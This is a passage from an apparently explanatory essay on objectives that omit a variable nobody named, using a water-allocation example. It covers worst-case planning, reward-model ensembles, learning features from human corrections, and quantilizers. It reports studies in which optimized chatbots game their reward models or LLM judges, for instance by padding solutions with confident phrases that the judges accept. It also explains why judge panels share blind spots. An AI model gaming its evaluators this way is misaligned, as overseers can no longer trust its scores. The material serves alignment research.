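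They also measured the effect of caution on 100 random grids, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best possible policy as 100. The cautious version maximized its average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. With their fast approximation to the posterior, caution lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9 and raised the worst-10% return only from 49.0 to 49.7. With a slower, more accurate posterior, the true return hardly changed (75.4 against 75.8) and the worst-10% return rose from 59.9 to 62.1. These gains are small, with standard errors of two to four points on the worst-10% figures. But the rewards on the grids came from the same distribution as the robot's prior, so the grids contained nothing like lava, and the test gives little evidence of how much caution helps when such a hazard is present.

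By the uncertain robot's estimate, the best possible policy did very badly, with a return of −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the best policy did not specifically avoid the rest.

### A worst case without a list of features

An agent can also take the worst case over a much larger set of rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with a proxy and a reference policy, which is some existing way of behaving. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations the reference policy visits. The agent then maximizes its reward under the worst function with that correlation. For a policy that stays within familiar situations, this worst case works out, up to constants, as

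r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(D − P²),

where P is the policy's average proxy reward (scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy) and D measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. With r near 1 the agent mostly trusts the proxy, and with a smaller r it pays more for departing from familiar behaviour. In situations that the reference policy never visits, the correlation puts no limit on the reward, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad.

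This set can include rewards that depend on a neglected variable, because nobody has to list the features. Liu and colleagues also built a version that considers only weighted sums of known features, to make the agent less cautious and its worst cases easier to interpret. They then scored both versions using features that were missing from training. In a simulated pandemic, for example, the true reward had a political term that the proxy lacked. The version limited to known features lost much of its advantage, while the general version did nearly as well as before.

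The guarantee depends on knowing r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled method for determining it. The agent also has to estimate which situations are unfamiliar. In their experiments, some trained policies still visited places that the reference policy never had, and the worst-case scores exclude those runs.

### Asking instead of avoiding

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to making their method useful. The designer's answer can settle a disputed variable, so the agent no longer has to avoid it.

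In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice designs a flight-booking agent and is satisfied when it picks a $7 daytime nonstop flight. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly chose one. Their method asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best choice, but her answer shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight, a preference missing from her original reward function. In tests with simulated answers, the method led to better performance in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, even when the questions were small and randomly chosen.

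But if a feature is absent from the training environment, as lava was, questions about that environment can't reveal the feature's weight. Mindermann and colleagues propose designing new environments to reveal it. The 2018 paper *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* describes a related method, in which designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and the robot combines them as evidence. The robot can learn about lava if one of those environments contains it, but someone has to think of including it.

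### Does caution belong in the prior?

Armstrong accepts that some caution is needed but thinks a worst-case rule is the wrong way to get it. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues that anyone who prefers such a rule should have a reason to expect it to work better. If the reason is that the average might lead to some particular disaster, we can ask how bad the disaster would be and how much we would give up to avoid it, then put the answer into the candidate utility functions. The average will then guard against the disaster and still weigh it against other things.

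In the water example with cancelling weights, suppose that whichever hypothesis is right, there is also a 1% chance that letting the river fall below 4 units would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 10, while moving the river's 4 units to crops gains only 6 on average, so the agent leaves them in the river and picks (8, 0, 4). It has protected the river and can still move water from industry to crops, which the worst-case agent could not. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected loss would be 5 and the agent would drain the river.

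Armstrong objects that the worst-case rule ignores such trade-offs. If there are a trillion trillion variables, only one of them is essential, and nobody knows which, a worst-case agent treats a loss in any of them as a loss of the essential one. The agent would also give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of repairing a variable that has already gone negative.

Armstrong calls the argument "not fully proven" and worries that, in practice, people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs, in which case a crude minimum could be safer. This seems to me the most serious problem with the argument. We can have good reason to think our probabilities are unreliable without knowing which ones to change, and in the river example above, the outcome depended on the difference between 0.5% and 1%.

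A different objection came from a commenter who imagined an opponent hiding landmines along a vehicle's possible routes. If we can't predict where the mines are, the commenter argued, we have to use game theory and look for the worst distribution of mines, because the opponent will choose that one. Suppose there are two equally long roads and one mine. An agent that gives each road a 50% chance of being mined has no reason to vary its route. If it always takes the first road, an opponent who knows this will hit it every time. An agent that guards against the worst case picks a road at random and gets hit half the time, whatever the opponent does.

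A strong optimizer can find the errors in its own utility function much as an opponent would, because it searches for whatever scores highest. This can happen even though hazards usually aren't set deliberately, and nobody hid the lava to trap Alice's robot. A Bayesian agent could correct for these errors if it had accurate beliefs about them, but the probabilities it relies on may again be unreliable.

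Recent work puts much of the caution into the prior, as Armstrong recommends. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards from familiar behaviour, it expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of losing a lot. Suppose L is 100 and a familiar plan earns 0.9. A new plan that would otherwise earn 1 is not worth trying if the agent thinks the chance of earning −100 exceeds about 0.1%.

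This agent almost always maximizes an ordinary expected value, but some of its safety comes from handing control to a trusted mentor. It does this whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments that become rarer over time. The mentor needs to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognize every danger. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also relies on a mentor, and proves that an agent can earn high reward even where some mistakes are permanent.

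Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that its optimizing part will not cause any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. Emptying a river might be such an event, if the agent's sensors register it, even though none of its rewards involve rivers. The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and the safety result doesn't cover harms that take a long description to recognize.

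## Do ensembles of learned reward models share blind spots?

Worst-case planning protects an agent only where its hypotheses disagree. Researchers can measure how often learned hypotheses disagree where they are wrong. Most of the evidence comes from reward models, the networks that chatbot developers train to score answers the way people would.

Each reward model is one guess at what people value, so an ensemble of separately trained reward models is a rough stand-in for a posterior over human values. The average of their scores corresponds to posterior-mean utility, and the spread to the agent's uncertainty.

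An ensemble of reward models is only loosely analogous to a posterior. A posterior gives each hypothesis a probability that depends on how well it predicts the evidence, whereas the members of an ensemble are samples from a training procedure. If four of five members favour long answers, we learn that the procedure tends to produce such models, not that there is an 80% chance that people like long answers. A plausible function that fits the evidence will still be missing from the ensemble if training never finds it.

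A reward model has no written list of features, so nobody can look up which variables it leaves out. If every member of an ensemble neglects the same variable, the omission shows up as an error they all make.

### Twenty-five models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google tested ensembles on three tasks. These were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The researchers pretrained the language model T5 (gave it general training on a large body of text) five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the sample of text it sees. They then fine-tuned each network five times on the data for each task, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

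The models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The 25 largest ones for the Reddit task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores differed more under optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues generated 64 summaries of each post and kept the one that a given reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n. By that model's own scores, the kept summary was better than a random one by 2.21 on average. The improvement was 1.96 when scored by models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. By the lowest of these estimates, about a quarter of the apparent gain wasn't real, and models with the same pretraining would have revealed less than half of the excess.

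Averaging the scores of five reward models helped, especially when the models had different pretraining. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original chatbot's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and to 90.0% for five that didn't. Taking the lowest of those last five models' scores, which again required a common baseline, did slightly worse than averaging them, at 88.3%.

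Reinforcement learning moves a chatbot much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, and the ensembles sometimes failed under it. With the smallest reward models, the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot from 0.03 to 0.01. The referee's score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model. With an ensemble of five that had different pretraining, it still fell, but only from −0.34 to −0.82. For the largest reward models, they also used a second referee, which was not trained on the same preference data. They found more reward hacking with it than with the first, which suggests that the first referee shared some of the reward models' errors.

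Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the optimized chatbots had picked up:

- The helpful assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing like as long as these.
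- Factual summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting a number wrong.

Ensembles with different pretraining didn't prevent any of these, because all the members rewarded them. The Reddit summaries resemble the parkland example, in which a pattern that held over a small range was extended far beyond it. The paper's explanation is that ensembles show uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but tend to understate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

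### When ensembles work well

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got better results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and had it label pairs of answers. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

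They then searched through as many as 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the true reward of the chosen answer by about 30%, or by up to about 75% when some labels were flipped. With flipped labels, averaging the scores still led to overoptimization, meaning that the true reward started to fall as the search continued. It did not fall under two more cautious rules, one using the lowest of the five scores and the other subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the original chatbot. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

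These findings are compatible with the Google results. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any particular style of answer, so networks that partly memorize them are likely to make different errors, which an ensemble is good at exposing. The true reward in this experiment was also a network. If it overrated lists, a shared preference for lists would not have counted as an error.

### Splitting the error in two

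Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors an ensemble can remove. They call anything that scores answers a "judge", including reward models and chatbots asked for a rating. They model a judge's score as the answer's true quality, plus a constant for that judge and prompt, plus an error that varies from answer to answer. Part of this error may be common to all the judges, and the rest is specific to each.

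The water example splits neatly in this way. The true value is x + y + 3z, so the three candidates have these errors:

- 2x + y is wrong by x − 3z.
- x + 2y is wrong by y − 3z.
- x + y is wrong by −3z.

All three candidates include the term −3z, so any weighted average of them keeps it at full size. They differ only in their terms for x and y.

Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs of them is ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

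σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging five judges cuts the variance to a fifth. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8)σ² = 0.6σ², and even with infinitely many judges it would be 0.5σ².

Disagreement is the average squared gap between each judge's score and the panel's average. Once the judges' scores are on a common scale, its expected value is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

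| Correlation between errors | Variance left by 5 judges | Variance left by infinitely many | Disagreement among 5 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28σ² | 0.1σ² | 0.72σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 0.5σ² | 0.4σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.9σ² | 0.08σ² |

In each row, the variance left after averaging five judges and the disagreement among them add up to σ². So if two panels have equally accurate members, the panel that disagrees more has the more accurate average. An agent that looks only at disagreement would trust the panel in the last row most, although its average is the worst. Low disagreement can mean that the judges are all accurate or that they all make the same errors.

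### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. If h is any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, we can add h to the true quality of every answer and subtract it from every judge's error. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does anything calculated from the scores.

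For example, suppose five judges all rate an answer two points higher when it is a list. The scores would be the same whether people value the list that much or all five judges overrate lists by two points. Likewise, the three candidates in the water example would give each split of the water the same score whether or not the river had any value.

The earlier independence proof showed that no way of combining the candidates' scores gives the river any weight. This proof adds that nobody can discover from the scores alone that the river is missing. The two ways around this are to use information from outside the panel or to make assumptions about how the judges' errors arise. Afrin and Shihab mention CARE, a method that takes the second route by modeling hidden causes that affect several judges at once. It can separate these causes from quality if its assumptions about them are right.

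### More judges and harder search

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study a chatbot optimally tuned to the average of an ensemble of n reward models, with a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. They treat the ensemble's members as independent draws from all the reward models that a training procedure might produce. They prove (Theorem 3) that as n grows, the chatbot's true reward approaches that of a chatbot tuned to the average over all possible training runs, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

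If the errors are unbiased, that overall average is the true reward, and a large enough ensemble works as well as the true reward. If the training runs share a bias, the ensemble converges just as quickly to the chatbot that is best under the biased reward. Quadrupling the ensemble's size halves the bound on the random part of the gap but does not reduce the bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, but they offer shared bias as the explanation for the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

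The theorem is also uninformative about small ensembles under strong optimization, because it multiplies the gap by a constant that can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. For rewards between −5 and 5 and a penalty of 0.5, the paper's upper limit on this constant is about a billion.

Afrin and Shihab study the effect of choosing from more answers. Suppose a chatbot writes K answers and the panel's highest average score determines which one is used. Let v be the variance of the error in the average score. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer's quality is at most √(2v log K), apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice that.

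With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the bound on overrating is 2.04σ for 32 answers and 4.07σ for a million. It grows slowly but without limit as the number of answers increases. Adding judges helps surprisingly little, since an infinite panel choosing among 64 answers has the same bound as five judges choosing among 32.

These bounds assume that the errors stay well behaved on the answers the search produces. Afrin and Shihab extend them to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors remain calibrated at every step. They warn that calibration can fail when a chatbot keeps changing during training, and we should also expect it to fail in an unvisited region.

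### Measuring a shared error from outside

To estimate a shared error, researchers need an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. They often use one stronger judge as the anchor and count any difference from it as error. But if the anchor underrates an answer, every judge on the panel appears to overrate it by the same amount, so the anchor's noise cannot be distinguished from a shared error. In a simulation where the error in the panel's average score had a true variance of 0.625, an anchor with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626.

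Their correction measures the panel's error on each answer against two anchors separately, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the noise cancels out. In the same simulation, the corrected estimate was 0.623.

The correction therefore needs two anchors with independent errors, but the judges' errors were not independent. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models tended to rank answers to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders, so they can't both be good measures of quality there. The best candidates for anchors work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge.

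Their experiments with real reward models gave ensembles modest support. A panel of four judges from three families was only about as accurate as 1.5 independent judges. In a more careful test, they tried every combination of five judges on mathematics problems with known answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Averaging all five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated the chosen answers less than single judges did. They also tested taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and using CARE. The test found no detectable difference between these methods and plain averaging in how often they picked correct answers, but all three overrated their chosen answers more.

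They also tried to turn the two-anchor method into a guarantee about how far a search could go wrong. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was valid but too loose to be informative. A useful one would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

### Do different model families make different mistakes?

An obvious way to reduce shared error is to use judges from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families. Each model decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

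The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the nine models were about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. This number comes from rearranging the variance formula to get J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

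People also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are minority readings. But a shared tendency to find the same items hard explained only a small part of the shortfall. Kohli got similar numbers on two other sets of sentences, and on both the best single judge beat the panel.

A panel of judges with correlated errors can still do better than each of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found this with 21 judge configurations that amounted to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another from a family already on the panel.

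More capable models don't seem to make more varied errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with another measure of similarity. It also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Both studies predate today's models, whose errors would be even more alike if the trend has continued.

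Part of the similarity between reward models comes from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. More generally, Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships and Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement.

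Reward models in an ensemble built entirely on Gemma would all share the first bias, so comparing their scores would not reveal it. If the ensemble mixed the two families, their scores would differ, and a cautious agent could notice the disagreement. Mixing families can therefore expose a bias, but only if the families don't both have it.

### Training against a panel

The correlations above come from ordinary questions, but optimization pushes a model toward the cases where judges fail. Improving the judge helps to some extent. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model against a single judge that checked answers against a list of criteria, then had a separate panel check the same answers. With a weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less. With a stronger judge, the two scores stayed close, but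 the panel still rejected 15–21% of the criteria that the judge newly credited in medicine and 19–28% of those in science. The paper treats the panel as a better reference, not as the truth, and these figures would miss any tricks that also fooled the panel.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained directly against a panel of judges and could check the results against known answers. They began with a single judge. A small language model solved school mathematics problems and received a higher reward the more probability the judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The judge was the same model and didn't see the true answers. Accuracy still rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they based the reward on the true answers.

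With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started filling its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and repeating its final answer over and over.

The researchers then added three judges from other developers and averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities. Under this rule, one low probability lowers the reward a lot. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 0.31. The reward rose more smoothly than before, but the late collapse still happened, and accuracy fell as the ensemble's reward increased. The model had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

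Outside information did work. Rentschler and Roberts returned to the single judge and showed it the true answers to some of the problems. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training, and with answers to 1% it declined slightly. That is remarkably little outside information, but it was available because the mathematics problems came with an answer key. There is no answer key for a variable that nobody has thought of.

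## What can be done about a variable nobody has named?

When nobody knows which variable is missing, designers can try to help the agent discover it, stop the agent from disturbing things its objective leaves out, or make the agent optimize less. All of these need information about the missing variable from somewhere other than the agent's list of hypotheses.

### Making the set contain the right values by definition

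Armstrong's case for averaging requires the true values to be among the candidates. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong explained that designers could ensure this by specifying a procedure for producing utility functions instead of writing them down one by one. The procedure would take observations of people, apply "normative assumptions" about how each observation should change the estimate of their values, and produce a utility function. The correct values are defined as whatever this procedure produces, so they are necessarily in the set.

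This guarantees that the agent's target is among its hypotheses, but not that people would endorse the target. If the procedure uses only records of harvests and factory output, it will produce a function of crops and industry, and the river will still end up empty. Demski replied that the procedure would probably be more robust if designers assumed that the truth may be missing from the set of hypotheses. They could then do without an enormous set, which they may not be able to build anyway. Demski also thought this assumption was closer to reality, because people don't exactly have a utility function, but admitted to not having fully absorbed Armstrong's idea.

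Armstrong added that the procedure doesn't have to identify every problem in advance, as long as it identifies each one as a problem when it comes up. An agent could then start with no view about rivers, provided it recognized the loss before causing it.

A commenter in the same discussion suggested that when an agent has a very unusual plan, it should try to invent a new hypothesis that fits all the evidence so far and makes the plan a disaster. In the water example, an agent about to choose (12, 0, 0) would look for a utility function that explains people's choices and gives an empty river a terrible score. The true function, x + y + 3z, is an obvious candidate. But such a function exists for almost any plan, since the agent can always invent a penalty for whatever the plan changes. The agent needs some way to judge which hypotheses are plausible, or it will never do anything new.

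### Adding variables as the agent learns

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* concedes that averaging can't protect a missing variable, and Armstrong gives this as the reason for working on "model splintering". A model splinters when an agent moves to a richer description of the world in which its old goal no longer has one clear meaning.

Suppose the agent's reward counts the water it delivers to fields, and all the water so far has been fresh. The agent then learns about salt. Its old reward could now mean all water or only fresh water. Both versions fit everything the agent has seen, but they give different rewards for pumping salty groundwater onto the fields. Under Armstrong's proposal, the agent uses this difference to decide when to ask a person or become more cautious, so nobody has to list salt in advance.

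The river is a harder case because the agent's old reward never depended on it, even indirectly. Learning more about rivers doesn't make 1.5x + 1.3y ambiguous. For such cases, Armstrong proposes penalizing the agent for moving background features away from the values they had while people were expressing their preferences. The river held about 4 units during that time, so the agent would lose points for emptying it, even though no hypothesis gives the river any value. The agent needs only a model of the world that includes rivers, which is much easier to get than a correct model of what people want.

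Taken literally, this rule forbids almost everything, since even the date moves outside its old range. Designers therefore have to say which features may change freely, which requires knowing which ones matter. They also need a way to tell natural extensions of a goal from contrived ones. For example, "Deliver water to fields, except on Tuesdays" fits the old evidence if no deliveries took place on a Tuesday. A preference for simple extensions would exclude it, but there is no agreed measure of simplicity.

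### Learning a feature from a correction

Robots can already learn new features from people in simple settings. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, started from the check that Bobu and colleagues had developed for whether a robot's features can explain what a person does. Their method tells the robot what to do when the answer is no:

1. The robot carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes its arm away. None of the robot's features explains the push well, so its confidence in them falls below a threshold.
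2. The robot asks for "feature traces". The person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The person repeats this from several heights and directions.
3. A small neural network learns to give each position a number between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace. Each pair of positions on a trace is a training example, so a trace with 21 positions provides 210.
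4. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push and uses it to set the weight.

The researchers taught a robot arm six features this way, including distance from a laptop and keeping a cup upright, and tested what it had learned on 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. The learned rewards worked better in new situations than those from a method based on full demonstrations, and required much less human input. A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), let people teach the features one by one before the robot combined them into a reward.

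An agent dividing water could do something similar. If a person picked the fuller river all twenty times, the agent could ask for an example of what it was missing. The person could then show it a series of splits from (4, 4, 4) down to (4, 4, 0).

Bobu and colleagues assume that the person knows what they were trying to correct, which is reasonable for somebody who has just pushed a robot's arm. Their method can therefore find a variable that the designer forgot only if a user has noticed it. The robot must also be able to compute the missing feature from its inputs. In these experiments, the inputs described the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand, so the robot could not have learned to keep away from heat.

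Even when the person knows what is wrong, the robot may draw the wrong conclusion. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an object that has moved since training, so that an old feature refers to the wrong place. The robot shifts the person's correction to the object's old position and checks whether an existing feature would have explained the correction there. If so, it repairs that feature.

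Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a single push on a robot's arm changes many things. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They let the person edit the scene as well as correct the robot. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the robot's motion never changed, only the moved object can explain the edit.

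In one of their tests, a laptop stood next to a cup, and only the laptop mattered. None of the methods could learn this from corrections of the robot. When given edits that moved the laptop, one of the new models learned a feature close to the right one, two others marked too wide an area as off limits, and the 2020 method failed. These are early results, since the researchers produced the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study. They also wrote by hand the list of object attributes, such as open, fragile or hot, so the robot can learn a preference about open cups only because they included "open".

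Language models could lengthen such lists. Merker and colleagues use one to judge which features are likely to matter for a task, and they note that language models can also generate the features. Their robot looks for features that varied a lot across a person's demonstrations, then tells the person which ones it is unsure about. A language model would surely mention rivers to somebody allocating water, so using one should catch many careless omissions. Language models are less promising for harms that nobody has written about. Long lists also require a lot of computation, because the robot considers every subset of features it may have misunderstood, and 20 features have about a million subsets.

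### Leaving unmentioned attributes alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows a robot driving the attributes its proxy doesn't mention to their minimum. They also consider a robot that must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is the true utility function with those attributes fixed at the same values, the two are equal in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (their Proposition 2).

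If the recommender that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) must leave diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise revenue and engagement only to about 3.7 each. True utility still rises from 18 to 19.5, close to the best possible 20, instead of falling to 14.1.

It is hard to hold a variable constant when nobody has listed it. Researchers have tried penalizing changes to the state of the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly. Almost any useful action changes countless things, most of which don't matter. It also isn't always clear what leaving something alone means. If a drought lowers the river from 4 units to 3, should the agent keep it at 3 or restore it to 4? One proposal they cite, by Armstrong and Levinstein, compares the world with how it would have been without the AI, so the agent would keep the river at 3. An agent following that rule wouldn't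 dry up the river itself, but it would let a drought do so.

### Replacing the proxy repeatedly

People could also give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that this isn't enough by itself. A badly behaved robot could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react. Against the worst such robot, the best strategy is to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3).

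They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which never destroys resources and reduces an attribute missing from the proxy only to increase one included in it. The people designing the proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a small amount of extra resources adds the most true utility. By Theorem 3, if these attributes are strictly more sensitive than the rest, any efficient increase in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the robot stays close to where it started. Each trade moves resources from something less valuable at the margin to something more valuable. The guarantee is only local because sensitivities change as the attributes do.

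In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At (3, 3, 6, 6), revenue and engagement have twice the sensitivity of the other two attributes, so the designers' original proxy is the right one at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point the proxy does harm. People can replace it before then if the robot moves slowly enough relative to how often they update its proxy.

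Combining both ideas gives the strongest result. At each step, people put only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds everything else constant. Proposition 5 states that this process converges to the best feasible state, assuming diminishing returns, increasing costs and the compactness condition from Theorem 2. The table shows the process for the recommender, where each proxy covers one attribute of each kind and is optimized to its maximum.

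| Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 |
| Revenue, diversity | (5.24, 3, 5.24, 6) | 19.49 |
| Engagement, well-being | (5.24, 4.74, 5.24, 4.74) | 19.97 |
| Revenue, engagement | (5, 5, 5.24, 4.74) | 19.99 |
| Diversity, well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Neth objects that this requires people to measure what they couldn't measure in the first place. Any attribute may eventually have to go into the proxy, so people must be able to measure all of them, and they must also be able to measure true utility to calculate sensitivities. If they could do both, it's not clear why they would need a proxy. Keeping the other attributes constant is also difficult if nobody can measure them. The result also relies on the compactness condition that Neth criticizes.

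I think these objections are right, and a variable nobody has thought of poses an even more basic problem. The people in this model know about all the attributes but can't fit them all into one proxy. They can use the scheme to decide when to switch from revenue to well-being, but it doesn't help people who have never considered well-being. Using several proxies at once and requiring good results on all of them, as in the reward-model ensembles of the previous section, has the same limitation because, as Neth points out, even a set of proxies can miss a feature that matters. Still, Neth accepts the broader lesson that people can sometimes avoid failure by changing the proxy over time.

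### Quantilizers

Designers can also make the agent optimize less. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts with a base distribution P, a trusted source of actions such as the things people ordinarily do. It ranks these actions by its utility function and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what the base distribution would produce. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cut-off as the lowest score that a random action from P exceeds with probability at most q.

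Quantilizers come with a guarantee about harms that nobody has named. Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

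Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under P).

The cost c could be damage to the river, or to something that nobody will think of for fifty years. If ordinary behaviour causes little of that damage, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most 100 times as much on average. An optimizer has no such limit, because it may always take an action that people would almost never take.

Suppose people's plans differ only in how many units they move from the river to crops. They move none 90% of the time, one unit 9% of the time, two 0.9%, three 0.09% and all four 0.01%. Each unit raises the agent's posterior-mean utility by 1.5 and lowers true value by 2.

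| Fraction q | Average units taken from the river | Chance that the river empties | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates people) | 0.11 | 0.01% | 19.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.1% | 17.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.11 | 1% | 15.8 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 10% | 13.8 |
| 0.0001 (always takes the top plan) | 4 | 100% | 12 |

The guarantee holds in every row. With q = 0.1, the expected loss is 2.2, exactly the limit of ten times the 0.22 expected under ordinary behaviour. But true value falls with each row down the table, because the agent ranks the plans in the wrong order. A quantilizer limits the damage from a bad ranking but doesn't correct it. It is worth using when the ranking also gets something right, such as which plans repair leaking pipes.

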